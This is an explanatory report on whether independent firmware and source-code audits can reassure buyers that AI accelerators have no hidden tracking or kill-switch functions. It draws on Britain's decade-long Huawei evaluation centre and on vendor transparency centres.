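# Independent firmware and source-code audits as an answer to distrust of AI chip vendors

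## What would an outside inspection of an AI chip have to prove?

An AI accelerator is a processor for training and running AI models. Most accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the dominant vendor is the American company Nvidia. Some governments want accelerators to report their location or to stop working without a licence, and the American Chip Security Act is one result. A governed chip is an accelerator with a built-in function of this kind that a government has required or requested. Foreign buyers fear that someone could use governed chips to spy on them, or could switch the chips off. In 2025 China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia over a claim that its chips could track their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied the claim while urging American policymakers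 to drop their own proposals for tracking and disabling features, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

Distrust of electronics vendors is older than AI chips. The Norwegian computer scientist Olav Lysne wrote *The Huawei and Snowden Questions* (2018) when Western countries were arguing over Chinese telecoms equipment. The book traces the problem to the power that a maker of electronics keeps after the sale. The customer cannot see most of what the equipment can do. The maker can change the equipment's behaviour later through software updates, and can use an internet connection to receive information from it or even operate it.

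One proposed remedy is to let outsiders inspect the product. They might examine its circuits, its firmware (the low-level software that runs on a device's controllers and starts and manages the hardware) or its source code, the program as people write and read it. A program called a compiler translates source code into a binary, the machine-readable form that the vendor ships. The outsiders are looking for a hidden function, which is anything the chip or its firmware can do that the vendor has not disclosed to the buyer.

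### Where a hidden function could sit

The circuits are a chip's lowest layer. The H100, a data-centre accelerator that Nvidia introduced in 2022, has about 80 billion transistors. A deliberate, undisclosed change to a chip's circuits is called a hardware trojan, and a software update cannot remove it.

The root of trust, a small part of the chip's circuitry, checks the first firmware to run, and all later checks depend on it. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together how this works on the H100. A small controller starts first, from code fixed in the chip. The driver, the host server software that operates the accelerator, then sends this controller a piece of firmware, and the controller checks Nvidia's digital signature on it before letting it run. That firmware checks the much larger control firmware, which takes over a second controller that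 initialises the GPU and manages its resources. A third controller appears to handle most of the security functions. On some boards, a separate chip from another company, Microchip, also checks the first firmware.

All these signatures depend on a signing key, a secret that a vendor uses to mark firmware as genuine so that the chip will accept it. A valid signature shows who released the firmware but not what it does, so a hidden function added by the vendor would pass every signature check.

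The driver is itself a possible hiding place, since it runs on the server and handles data on its way to the accelerator. The management software that operators use to monitor and configure their machines is another, including the software on the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that can reach the GPU without going through the driver. The last layer is the update channel. Nvidia typically bundles the H100's control firmware with its driver releases, as Gu and colleagues note, so a customer who installs a new driver may also be installing new firmware on the chip.

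### What buyers are afraid of

People often use "backdoor" and "kill switch" to refer to four different things they fear. These would require different mechanisms, and disconnecting the network would help much more against some than others.

| Feared function | What it needs | Network connection |
|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | Firmware, driver or management software that sends or answers messages; a secret key in the chip if the answer has to be hard to fake | Yes |
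| Remote disabling | Circuits or firmware able to halt or slow the chip, and a way for a command to reach them | Yes, though the command could travel inside ordinary data |
| Licence check | A usage meter, a stored key and a throttle, in circuits or firmware | No |
| Covert copying of data | Any layer that can read the accelerator's memory or the data on its way there | Yes, at least now and then |

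Location verification means checking where a chip is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual proposal. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after t seconds puts the chip within c × t / 2 of the server, where c is the speed of light. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the region. A covert version could be much cruder, because software that sends a message home reveals the internet address the message came from.

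Disabling a chip remotely requires getting a command to it. Lysne opens with the best-known story, an unproven claim that Syrian radar failed during an Israeli air raid in 2007 because a European chip maker had built in a kill switch. He also cites an experiment that is harder to dismiss. Researchers opened a whole computer system to attack by adding 1,341 logic gates to a chip. The extra gates checked incoming network packets for a particular checksum and installed the contents of a matching packet as new firmware. A firewall that allows ordinary traffic might also let such a packet through.

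Unlike a shutdown command, a licence check stops the chip when a message fails to arrive. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design in which a licence is a signed file that permits a certain amount of computation on one particular chip. The chip verifies the signature against a public key in its memory, rejects any licence number lower than the last one it used, and counts its work (in clock cycles, for example) until the allowance runs out. It then shuts down or slows. An air gap, meaning complete separation from outside networks, therefore protects a buyer against a shutdown command but not against an expired licence, though an operator could presumably carry licences in by hand.

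Covert copying has the best-documented precedents. Lysne recounts that in 2016 a security firm found firmware on several models of Android phone sending users' text messages, contact lists and call histories to a server in China. Data on an accelerator is exposed to copying because a GPU can only compute on code and data that are unencrypted in its memory. Nvidia sells a protection called confidential computing, which encrypts the traffic between the server's processor and the GPU. This protects the customer from whoever runs the server, but not from Nvidia itself, because the keys are kept in Nvidia's own components.

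Some of these functions are closer to existing products than others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates software location checks as a near-term prospect, but lists hardware off-switches and remote disablement as still requiring research. These ratings should not reassure a worried buyer much, because they are for mechanisms that have to withstand an owner who knows about them and wants to defeat them. A vendor hiding a switch from an owner who has no idea where to look has a much easier task. Some of the mechanisms may also need no new hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests it may be possible to write firmware that makes existing accelerators depend on occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator.

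### Declared functions and hidden ones

If a vendor declares a control function, inspectors can read the relevant code, run the function and compare the results with its specification. For example, a location reply should contain the challenge, the chip's identity and a signature. A licence check should stop the chip when the allowance reaches zero and at no other time.

Even then, inspectors have to show that the function does what the vendor declared and nothing else, though they only have to rule out other behavior within a small component. If they succeed, Ansari still expects many states to find a declared off-switch controlled by a foreign government unacceptable, however well it works.

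An inspector looking for a hidden function has no specification to check against and must search the whole product. Nvidia says in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips have no hard-wired switch of this kind, which it contrasts with optional software features that the user controls. That may well be true, but someone who distrusts Nvidia cannot use its word as evidence and needs another way to establish that there is no such switch.

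One example is enough to prove that a chip has a hidden function, but proving that it has none means ruling one out in every circuit and every line of code, for every input the chip could ever receive. Testing alone cannot do this. If a function activates only when the chip receives a particular 64-bit number, a laboratory trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try all 1.8 × 10^19 possibilities. The function may also stay hidden whenever it detects a test. Volkswagen's engine controllers cut diesel emissions when they detected a test, but on the road the engines emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Lysne points out that the engine's behaviour revealed the fraud, and that nobody had found it by analysing the electronics.

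Reading the code is attractive because a reader may spot the comparison with the odd 64-bit number without having to guess the number. But malware hunters normally compare a suspect system with a clean copy, and here the clean copy would have to come from the vendor under suspicion. A hidden function can also be hard to recognize, because a deliberate flaw can look just like an ordinary programming mistake, and complex products are full of those. Petrie and Aarne list "no intentional security flaws" as a requirement for a trustworthy governed chip, separate from the absence of backdoors.

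### The chain of claims

A clean report from inspectors is worth something to a buyer only if several other things are true:

1. The inspectors saw everything that could hold a hidden function.
2. They would have noticed one.
3. The delivered product matches what they saw.
4. Later updates will not change it.
5. The buyer can believe the inspectors.

To see everything, inspectors would need the firmware of every controller, the driver, the management software, parts from other suppliers, the circuit designs, and the tools that turned all of this into a product. That is more than a vendor's offer to "open the source code" suggests. The vendor may not know everything itself. Schneier (2019), in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust*, estimates that thousands of people could each, acting alone, slip a back door into a finished product. The American National Security Agency tampered with Cisco routers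 to obtain internet traffic, and Lysne notes that there is no evidence Cisco was aware of it. An honest vendor could therefore show inspectors all it has and still leave something out. Whether inspectors would notice a problem in what they are shown depends on their skill, time and tools.

Even if inspectors read all the source code carefully, they would still have to show that it matches the binary on the customer's chip. This demonstrated match is called binary equivalence. The cleanest way to establish it is a reproducible build, a build process that produces the same binary, bit for bit, whoever runs it on the same source. Without proof of binary equivalence, the vendor could ship a different program from the one it showed inspectors, or a doctored compiler could add a function that appears nowhere in the source.

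Modern accelerators offer attestation, a signed statement by a device about which firmware it is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the signature chains back to the manufacturer's root of trust. On the H100, the statement holds 64 records, with cryptographic fingerprints of components such as firmware, and the customer's software compares them with reference values downloaded from Nvidia. A match therefore shows that the chip reports the firmware Nvidia says it should have, which is useful against a thief or a dishonest data-centre operator. For attestation to be useful against Nvidia, someone independent would have to tie those reference values to the source code that inspectors read, and the customer would still be relying on Nvidia's circuits to report accurately.

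Updates can also invalidate an inspection, because each one can replace the code that the inspectors approved. Customers install them because skipping them would leave known security holes open. Lysne concludes that a buyer has to ask whether the vendor will stay trustworthy for the entire life of the product. Some devices also have rollback protection, which Petrie and Aarne describe as a rule that the device runs only firmware with a version number above a stored value. The rule keeps attackers from reinstalling old, vulnerable firmware, but it could also keep a customer from reinstalling the last version that anyone inspected.

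The final claim is that the buyer can believe the inspectors, which depends on who appointed them, who pays them and who decides what they may publish. An American laboratory's clean report on an American chip may satisfy the US government but not persuade the Chinese government at all.

These claims can be combined using probability. Let h be the buyer's initial estimate that the chip contains a hidden function, and d the chance that the inspectors would find and report it if it were there. Assume they never raise a false alarm. After a clean report, the buyer's estimate should fall to h(1 − d) / (1 − hd). We get d by multiplying four probabilities: that the inspectors' material includes the part with the function in it, that the material matches the product, that the inspectors notice the function, and that they report it. If each is 90 per cent, an invented figure for illustration, d is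 about 66 per cent, and a clean report takes a buyer who started at 30 per cent down to about 13. If the chance of noticing is only 20 per cent and the others stay the same, the report takes the buyer from 30 per cent to about 27. The formula does not cover updates, because a report on today's firmware is no evidence about next year's.

### Who could do the inspecting

In a government laboratory, state employees or people under state supervision examine the product. The best-known similar arrangement is Britain's centre for evaluating Huawei equipment, which worked under government oversight. A government laboratory can convince its own government, and perhaps that government's allies.

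A transparency centre is a site run by the vendor where visitors may read source code under supervision. The vendor chooses the visitors and controls what they can see and which tools they can use. A hired reviewer is a specialist firm under contract to either the vendor or the buyer, and it matters a lot which one. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which builds on the controls of the American standards body NIST, lets either the buying organisation or an independent third party review suppliers.

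Publishing the source code lets anyone inspect it, so no one has to choose the inspectors. O'Gara and colleagues suggest making the design of governance mechanisms fully open source so that AI developers can see what the mechanisms do. They add that chip designers may reasonably fear theft of their designs and attacks on their security features, and so would publish only the mechanism. That could be enough to check a declared function, but a hidden function could be in the unpublished parts of the chip.

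Physical examination starts from the delivered product instead of the vendor's files. In the mildest form, the buyer tests a sample of accelerators before accepting the shipment. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for tests to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests check only declared functions, and a chip that rejects unsigned firmware will still accept whatever its vendor signs. A more thorough examination involves cutting chips open and comparing their circuits with the design, but this destroys the samples and so provides no direct evidence about the chips that go into service. Ansari cites an AI auditing framework whose highest level of assurance includes destructive hardware testing, short-notice visits, and continuous monitoring. Its creators judge that level "not yet technically and organizationally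 feasible".

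## What did Britain's inspection of Huawei find, and why did it not settle the matter?

Britain spent a decade inspecting equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company it did not fully trust. British telecoms operators had put the equipment into networks that the government counted as critical national infrastructure. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the government. Its staff could read Huawei's source code on their own premises, write their own analysis tools, and build copies of operators' networks to attack.

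From 2018 the board overseeing HCSEC gave only "limited assurance" about Huawei's equipment because the company's software was badly made. It never reported a deliberate backdoor. In July 2020 the government announced that operators would have to remove the equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. The official reason for this change of policy was American sanctions.

### A laboratory owned by the company it inspected

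Huawei owned HCSEC, employed its staff and paid for it. In 2014 the government added an Oversight Board to check that the centre was independent and competent. The board's first annual report, *HCSEC Report*, traces the board to a review by the National Security Adviser, to whom it then reported each year.

The board's first chair was Ciaran Martin of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He kept the position when he went on to lead the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps protect British networks. The deputy chair was a senior Huawei executive, and the other members included Huawei managers, government officials and security chiefs from operators such as BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed. The NCSC alone decided which products mattered to national security, and it also approved HCSEC's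 programme of work.

Huawei and GCHQ chose the centre's director together. When they filled the post in 2015, Huawei drafted the job specification, GCHQ agreed to it, and the two sides picked three people to interview. Martin chaired a panel that included GCHQ's technical director and Huawei's global head of cyber security. The panel chose David Pollington of Microsoft, who then travelled to Shenzhen, where Huawei ratified his appointment (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2016).

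HCSEC staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the British intelligence services must hold. New recruits worked under escort until it was granted, which typically took six months. This made hiring slow. Between April and December 2015, HCSEC received 359 applications and made 12 offers. Nine people accepted, but one dropped out before starting. In 2017, three recruits who had already started work failed their vetting and had to leave.

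The accountants Ernst & Young audited HCSEC's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year, using staff who held the same clearance. They checked budgets, hiring, purchasing, the planning of evaluations, Huawei's cooperation and the reporting of results. They found some smaller problems but never a major one. In 2019, for instance, Huawei was late with 5 of the 30 pieces of hardware HCSEC had requested and 3 of the 27 software deliveries, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020).

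The board agreed that Ernst & Young would not assess whether the whole arrangement was a suitable way to test Huawei's products, how skilled the staff were, or how good their testing was. The NCSC reviewed the staff and testing itself and repeatedly called them world-class. The agreed scope also excluded who could enter the building or get into its computer systems. Government security teams assessed HCSEC's new building, which opened in 2018, and found it secure enough, but the audits do not show whether anyone at Huawei could have read the inspectors' files.

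Huawei's ownership of HCSEC caused a more ordinary problem in 2020. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) refers, without giving details, to "a contractual matter" that had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products HCSEC examined. The board insisted that no contract or negotiation should unduly constrain that choice. It added that Huawei understood this position, but did not say that Huawei agreed.

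### What 39 people could cover

HCSEC did two main kinds of work. In product evaluations, analysts examined one product by itself, relying heavily on automated tools. In solution evaluations, which took much longer, they recreated the part of an operator's network where the equipment would run, using the operator's own settings where possible, and then looked for ways to attack it. HCSEC aimed to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years.

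The centre had 30 staff in early 2016 and 39 at the end of both 2019 and 2020. Its output rose faster than its staff until the pandemic closed the secure offices for part of 2020.

| Year of work | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | 4 | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | 27 | 3 | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | 3 | Limited assurance |
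| 2019 | 42 | 4 | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 24 | 5 | No overall improvement in software quality |

A software quality report brought the total for 2020 to 30 reports.

Huawei's way of releasing software made this workload heavier than necessary. The NCSC wanted all British operators to receive the same version of each product, so that HCSEC would have to examine it only once, and it wanted that version to be widely used abroad. But in 2019 the country's four operators were running five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network by radio. Huawei said that all five came from one global product line, but the board had seen no evidence for this, and the patches that distinguished the versions were extremely large. HCSEC therefore had to analyse a separate body of code for each operator and could not use analysis done in other countries.

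### Six years with incomplete code

In 2011, HCSEC first tried to demonstrate binary equivalence, meaning that the source code it read matched the installed binary. It could not, because it did not have the whole program. The Huawei team in China that prepared the source code for Banbury had been extracting only the code for features that British operators had bought. The board did not accuse Huawei of hiding anything, and the team may have thought that leaving out the other features was a sensible shortcut.

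In December 2016, Huawei promised to hand over full source code and the systems used to build it. It finished redelivering the code in 2017, three months early. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) notes that all the new packages contained more code than the old ones.

This makes the board's early verdicts look rather generous. For 2015-16 it advised that HCSEC had provided assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". Work on binary equivalence was then at an early stage, though the board thought it showed promise. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) reached the same overall conclusion for 2016-17, even though it already described both the missing source code and Huawei's inability to build a product twice and get a consistent binary.

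The verdict changed in July 2018 for two reasons. One was the missing link between source and binary. The other was that many of Huawei's circuit boards depended on another company's operating system. That company's long-term support would end in 2020, years before some of the products were due to retire, so new security holes might go unrepaired. Huawei said it was grateful for the feedback and committed to addressing the issues (ISPreview, *Gov Report Warns UK Telecoms May Face Security Risk from Huawei*, 2018).

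HCSEC and Huawei made some progress on binary equivalence that year. They had chosen four products from different product groups for a trial, and after a great deal of work they could repeatedly build one of them, a piece of broadband equipment, from source. The board expected the other three to follow in the first half of 2018 and everything else by mid-2020.

By the next report the programme had nearly stalled. No British operator could install the one repeatable version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have, and HCSEC had not finished checking the other three products. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes the problems its analysts found in how Huawei built its software. The build computers were not clean at the start, and many contained source code and other leftovers from earlier jobs. Some tools were long out of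 support. Some compilers could give different results from the same source, or changed their output according to the machine's settings.

HCSEC had described many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected the findings. HCSEC and the NCSC now agreed that redesigning the build process from scratch would be better than continuing to try to match individual products. The HCSEC test required only a binary equivalent to the one Huawei released, with any differences easy to explain, not an identical one.

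In 2019, HCSEC verified eight product builds, so the NCSC could at last be confident that inspectors had read the code operators were running in those products. Huawei also promised that, from December 2020, it would deliver binary equivalence for every official release of the network products it sold in Britain. The NCSC still doubted that this would last, because Huawei produced each match through a special project for Britain rather than its normal process. The board again reported eight builds for 2020 but did not make clear whether they were new.

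Even with a cooperative vendor and a laboratory of specialists, it took until the ninth year to establish the match for a handful of products. Much of the delay came from Huawei's disorderly engineering, and a vendor with a well-run build process might do it far more quickly. The NCSC regarded such a match as a routine by-product of good software engineering.

### What the inspectors found when they read it

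Binary equivalence shows only that the inspectors have the right code. The board added that equivalence provides no assurance about the code's quality, and much of Huawei's code was poor.

The most detailed figures come from HCSEC's 2018 comparison of two versions of Huawei's 4G base station, the later of which Huawei had intended to include its security improvements. HCSEC looked at how each version used OpenSSL, a widely used open-source library for encrypting network traffic. OpenSSL often handles data from untrusted sources, so its users need to keep it up to date, which is easiest if a product contains a single copy. The older version of the base station had 70 full copies of OpenSSL, spanning four versions, and 304 partial copies, spanning 14. The newer one was down to 6 full and 17 partial copies, but it still seemed to contain code with 10 publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating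 back to 2006.

HCSEC also counted how often the software handled memory unsafely. A program that copies incoming data has to check that the data fits into the space reserved for it. Otherwise, an attacker may be able to send too much, overwrite whatever is stored next to that space, and sometimes take control of the machine. Huawei's own rules required programmers to use functions that make this check. But on one circuit board that handled untrusted outside connections, unsafe versions made up about 11 per cent of direct calls to functions for copying memory, 22 per cent for copying text and 9 per cent for formatting text. In total, there were more than 1,000 unsafe calls.

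HCSEC found instructions in the source code that redefined functions with "safe" names so that the compiler would substitute unsafe ones. Someone reading the main program would see a call that followed the rules, while the binary contained one that broke them. The board thought some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". The likely motive was to satisfy an internal rule without doing the work, but someone who wanted to plant a weakness could use the same trick. The board warned that such redefinitions make a code auditor's job exceptionally hard.

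In 2018 HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators, and in 2019 the number rose significantly. The NCSC attributed the rise to better inspection and some especially poor components, rather than to the products getting worse. The 2019 discoveries included critical vulnerabilities in fixed-broadband equipment, which an attacker could reach from the customer's side. Operators had to take what the board called extraordinary action to limit the risk.

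Huawei repaired those vulnerabilities on time, but in doing so it added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences. Such a command is close to what people imagine a "backdoor" to be, yet the board treated it as carelessness, a sign of "a complete lack of security awareness". That judgement seems reasonable given everything else HCSEC had seen. However, it rested on the inspectors' impression of Huawei's competence, because they could hardly tell from the code why someone had written it.

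Huawei publicly accepted the criticism. In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019), it said it took the concerns very seriously and pointed to a company-wide programme to improve its software engineering, with an initial budget of $2 billion. The board welcomed the money but saw no plan for using it. In September 2018 it had asked Huawei for a plan to repair just one product, the 4G base station, and had found the answer unacceptable even after extending the deadline. A year later it noted serious vulnerabilities in a product that had already been through the improvement programme.

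### Bad code and backdoors

In both 2019 and 2020 the board stated that the NCSC did not believe the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference". This opinion covered only the cause of the defects HCSEC had found, not anything HCSEC had missed or had not yet examined. It was therefore not a finding that Huawei's equipment contained no backdoors, though people have sometimes taken it as one.

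Still, the statement is some evidence in Huawei's favour. Security-cleared specialists had spent years inspecting Huawei's products, with a growing set of tools and the backing of an intelligence agency that had a strong interest in what they found. The board said its published reports contained its full analysis and that it had not needed a confidential annex. If HCSEC had found a deliberate backdoor, it is hard to believe the government would have kept blaming the defects on poor engineering.

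How much this should change a worried buyer's suspicion depends on the weak points in the inspection. In the previous section's example, a clean report lowered the buyer's suspicion from 30 per cent to about 13. If the chance that the inspectors' material matches the product is 50 per cent instead of 90 (again an invented figure), the same report lowers suspicion only to about 21 per cent. For most of HCSEC's existence, nobody could have estimated that chance with confidence.

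The defects also made the question of backdoors less important in one respect, because a foreign intelligence service that knows of an ordinary programming error may be able to use it to do the same damage, and can deny having put it there. The board warned that an attacker who knew of the vulnerabilities and had enough access might read users' traffic or stop part of a network from working. It said a range of actors could exploit them, though the way British operators had built their networks made this harder. As far as the NCSC knew, the vulnerabilities described in the 2020 report had not been exploited in Britain.

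From 2012 HCSEC reported each problem at the same time to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters. Huawei had to know, because only Huawei could repair its own code. But if the Chinese government can compel Huawei to help its spies, these reports could also have given it a list of weaknesses in British networks, which stayed open until operators installed the repairs. That could take a long time. Work on the networks did not begin until 18 months after the NCSC identified the problem with the ageing operating system.

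To address this worry, the rules let HCSEC delay giving Huawei the full details of a vulnerability of national significance while Britain assessed and reduced the danger. HCSEC did this in 2019. The board did not say which vulnerability was involved, though the critical ones in broadband equipment date from the same year. Ernst & Young also found three cases in 2019 in which Huawei received reports before the NCSC or the operators did. All three concerned low-impact issues, and HCSEC changed its system so that this could not happen again.

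HCSEC could do nothing about Huawei's legal relationship with the Chinese government. Critics argued that a Chinese national security law obliged companies to work with the intelligence services, and IT World Canada remarked that the board, "as usual", did not address this. The issue was outside the board's remit, which covered products and the working of the centre. But the law was the main objection for many of Huawei's opponents, and even a perfect report on the code would not have answered it.

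People whose main concern was China could even use the reports against Huawei. The law firm Skadden wrote in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) that the 2019 report supported American officials' concerns with significant technical detail, although the British did not blame the Chinese state for the defects. Huawei had paid for the laboratory that produced this evidence, which another vendor would probably notice when considering a similar offer to a wary government.

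### How sanctions overtook the inspection

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies it names. The list soon included Huawei's British subsidiary and therefore HCSEC, the inspection centre Britain relied on to reduce the risk from Huawei. As a result, the centre had difficulty buying and importing security tools. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list but was still ultimately owned by Huawei.

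The effect on the equipment was more serious. Huawei began replacing American components with parts from other suppliers, and HCSEC started to analyse the modified products towards the end of 2019. Early analysis suggested that HCSEC would need more effort and skill to examine the hardware and offer the same confidence as before. The extra work might limit the number of products it could analyse, and so the number that operators could use. The board did not explain why the new parts needed closer study. Presumably HCSEC knew the old ones well after nine years, and Britain had less reason to distrust some of their makers.

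The poor findings did not at first persuade the government to exclude Huawei. In January 2020, after two reports that gave only limited assurance and a long review of telecoms suppliers, it announced that operators could keep using equipment from a vendor that posed a heightened risk if they applied extra safeguards. These included a plan that the NCSC had designed for that vendor. Huawei's plan included the continued work of HCSEC.

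In May 2020 the United States tightened its rules on goods that foreign companies make with American technology, which threatened Huawei's supply of chips. The NCSC concluded that the change would affect its and HCSEC's ability to provide sufficient assurance about some products, and advised operators to stop buying those products. On 14 July 2020 the government announced that operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and would have until 2027 to remove the equipment they already had. The Oversight Board noted that it had no input into these decisions.

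The official reasoning was about inspection. Britain had been willing to use equipment that it understood, despite the faults, but Huawei was about to start shipping equipment that Britain did not understand. This was surely not the only consideration, since the US government had been pressing its case against Huawei for some time, but the technical argument is sound on its own. HCSEC had built up its knowledge slowly, product by product, and a forced redesign made part of that knowledge obsolete.

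HCSEC kept working after the announcement, and its next report recorded Huawei's progress on specific repairs. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the boards with the ageing operating system. During 2020 they updated or replaced another 35 per cent, and a further 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life. Huawei also fixed all the vulnerabilities that HCSEC reported that year, to the NCSC's satisfaction. Even so, the oversight board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

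The NCSC expected operators to submit far fewer new products for evaluation. It still called HCSEC essential to managing the equipment already installed, because government policy made the presence of Huawei equipment conditional on a plan approved by the NCSC. Huawei confirmed that the centre would continue on its existing model for 2021. Parliament passed a new telecoms security law in November 2021. In October 2022 the government used it to turn its Huawei policy into legally binding directions to operators, which set a deadline of the end of 2027 for removing Huawei equipment from 5G networks.

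### Did the centre work?

The NCSC saw the discovery of so many defects as a sign of "the model working properly", and it still considered the arrangement the best way to manage the risk from Huawei. There are good reasons to agree. HCSEC found serious vulnerabilities that operators might otherwise have learned about from an attacker, and it got many of them fixed. The Strategist's *Huawei*, an Australian commentary written after the first four reports, credits the centre with making Huawei's products more secure. British operators were able to use the equipment for ten years under supervision that few other customers could have arranged.

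The same commentary uses the reports to argue that it is very difficult to assess products well enough to be sure that nobody will use them for spying. The record supports that too. For years the inspectors lacked part of the source code, and once they had it, they could not match it to most of the installed products. By the time they had matched it for eight builds, the hardware was changing. They could not at any stage have told the government that Huawei's equipment contained no hidden function, and the board never claimed that they could.

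It may have been unfair to expect the inspectors to prove that Huawei's products had no backdoor. The centre's formal objectives were to evaluate the products that British operators used, keep the government informed, improve its own techniques and help Huawei write better software. It could do all of that without such proof. But politicians and the public wanted to know whether Huawei was safe, and "sufficiently mitigated" sounded like an answer to that question.

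HCSEC's work was much more useful for managing the risks of equipment Britain had already bought than for justifying new purchases. The board could offer limited assurance about equipment already in British networks only because Britain understood the defects in it fairly well, "thanks largely to the work of HCSEC". In an extreme case, the NCSC could tell Huawei exactly how to repair a product, as it did with the broadband equipment in 2019. The board expected risk management to be harder for new products, because Huawei developed its software so inconsistently that knowledge of one product was a poor guide to the next.

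## Have transparency centres and government reviews changed what states buy?

Few vendors have given a government the year-round access that HCSEC had. They more often offer visits to a transparency centre. Microsoft, Huawei and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky have opened such centres, partly to reassure governments that distrust the vendor's home country.

Code reviews and similar inspections have helped sell some products. When a government wanted a product and set the test itself, it sometimes opened its market to vendors that passed. But it is hard to find a government that rejected a vendor because of the vendor's home country and then changed its mind after reading the vendor's code.

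### What a visitor may do

When Microsoft started its Government Security Program in January 2003, NATO and a Russian body authorised by the country's government communications agency had already signed up, according to Microsoft (2003). Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003) reported that member governments could read Windows source code with a licensed review tool but could not alter, recompile or disclose it. Without compiling the source, a government had no direct way to check that the code produced the copy of Windows on sale.

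The terms are looser now. According to Microsoft's *Transparency Centers*, a visit lasts between one day and two weeks and takes place on a private network with one server rack and eight client machines. Visitors can use a code search engine and a disassembler, which turns a binary back into instructions that a specialist can read, and can bring other tools if Microsoft approves them. They can compile components and compare individual binaries with the ones Microsoft ships. The available code covers Windows, Office and several server products. Agencies typically have to study the code through an online portal before they visit.

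Membership is free, but Microsoft's *Program Overview* limits it to national governments and recognised international organisations that sign an agreement and can protect confidential information. The agreement presumably determines what an agency may publish afterwards.

Over a two-week visit of ten eight-hour days, eight people who each read 200 lines an hour would get through 128,000 lines. That is about a quarter of one per cent of Windows, which is commonly estimated at around 50 million lines. Such a visit makes sense for an agency with a narrow question, and Microsoft's own examples include inspecting the random number generators on which encryption depends. It is a poor way to search for a hidden function that could be anywhere in the code.

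Kaspersky has offered broader access. By early 2023 it was letting visitors inspect the source code of its main consumer and business products and every version of its builds and virus-database updates. Visitors could also rebuild the code and compare the result with the released software, a check that HCSEC first completed for Huawei products in its ninth year. In July 2023 Kaspersky began showing visitors the code of all its business products that run on customers' own systems, according to its *Global Transparency Initiative*. Visitors may view the material but not change it, company experts assist them, and Kaspersky can refuse a request on security grounds.

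Huawei opened its Brussels centre in March 2019, a few months after a smaller laboratory in Bonn. Customers in Brussels can do both "white box" testing, in which testers can see how a product works inside, and "black box" testing, in which they cannot. Mobile operators may review the source code of their network equipment, according to SecurityWeek's *Huawei Opens Brussels Security Lab in Bid to Reassure EU*. Fortune (2019), comparing the German and Belgian laboratories with HCSEC, noted that they gave access only to network operators, not intelligence agencies. An operator can test whether equipment is safe to run, but it knows much less than an agency like GCHQ about how a foreign intelligence service might misuse the equipment.

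| | Microsoft | Kaspersky | Huawei in Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Programme began in 2003 | First centre opened in 2018 | Opened in 2019 |
| Sites | Four, previously five | 13 | One, plus the Bonn laboratory |
| Who may read code | Governments and international organisations | Cybersecurity agencies, regulators and business customers | Network operators |
| May visitors compile it? | Yes, components | Yes, to compare with released software | Not stated |
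| Published figures | More than 100 member agencies | 67 visits and seven product reviews | Capacity for five projects at once |

### How often anyone reads the code

Kaspersky's transparency centres had received just over 25 visits by June 2022, mostly from business customers. Visitors asked mainly about how the company handled data, and source-code reviews "happen only occasionally", according to Tech Economy's *Kaspersky opens three new Transparency Centers* (2022).

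The company's later figures conflict. It claimed 60 product reviews at the centres in the initiative's first five years, but Kaspersky (2026) reports 67 visits and only seven product reviews since the start. The older figure was probably a count of visits, because there were 25 visits by mid-2022 and 34 across 2022 and 2023, which add up to roughly 60. Seven reviews is very few for a programme that has 13 sites and has cost more than $9.4 million. By comparison, HCSEC evaluated 42 products in 2019 alone.

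Microsoft publishes membership figures for its Government Security Program but does not report how many agencies have read source code. The programme had 44 agencies from 26 governments and international organisations in 2015, according to eWeek's *NATO Signs Onto Microsoft's Government Security Program*, and now has more than 100 from over 40, according to Microsoft's *Government Security Program*. Governments evidently see some value in belonging, but members also receive information about threats and vulnerabilities, and some may have joined mainly for that.

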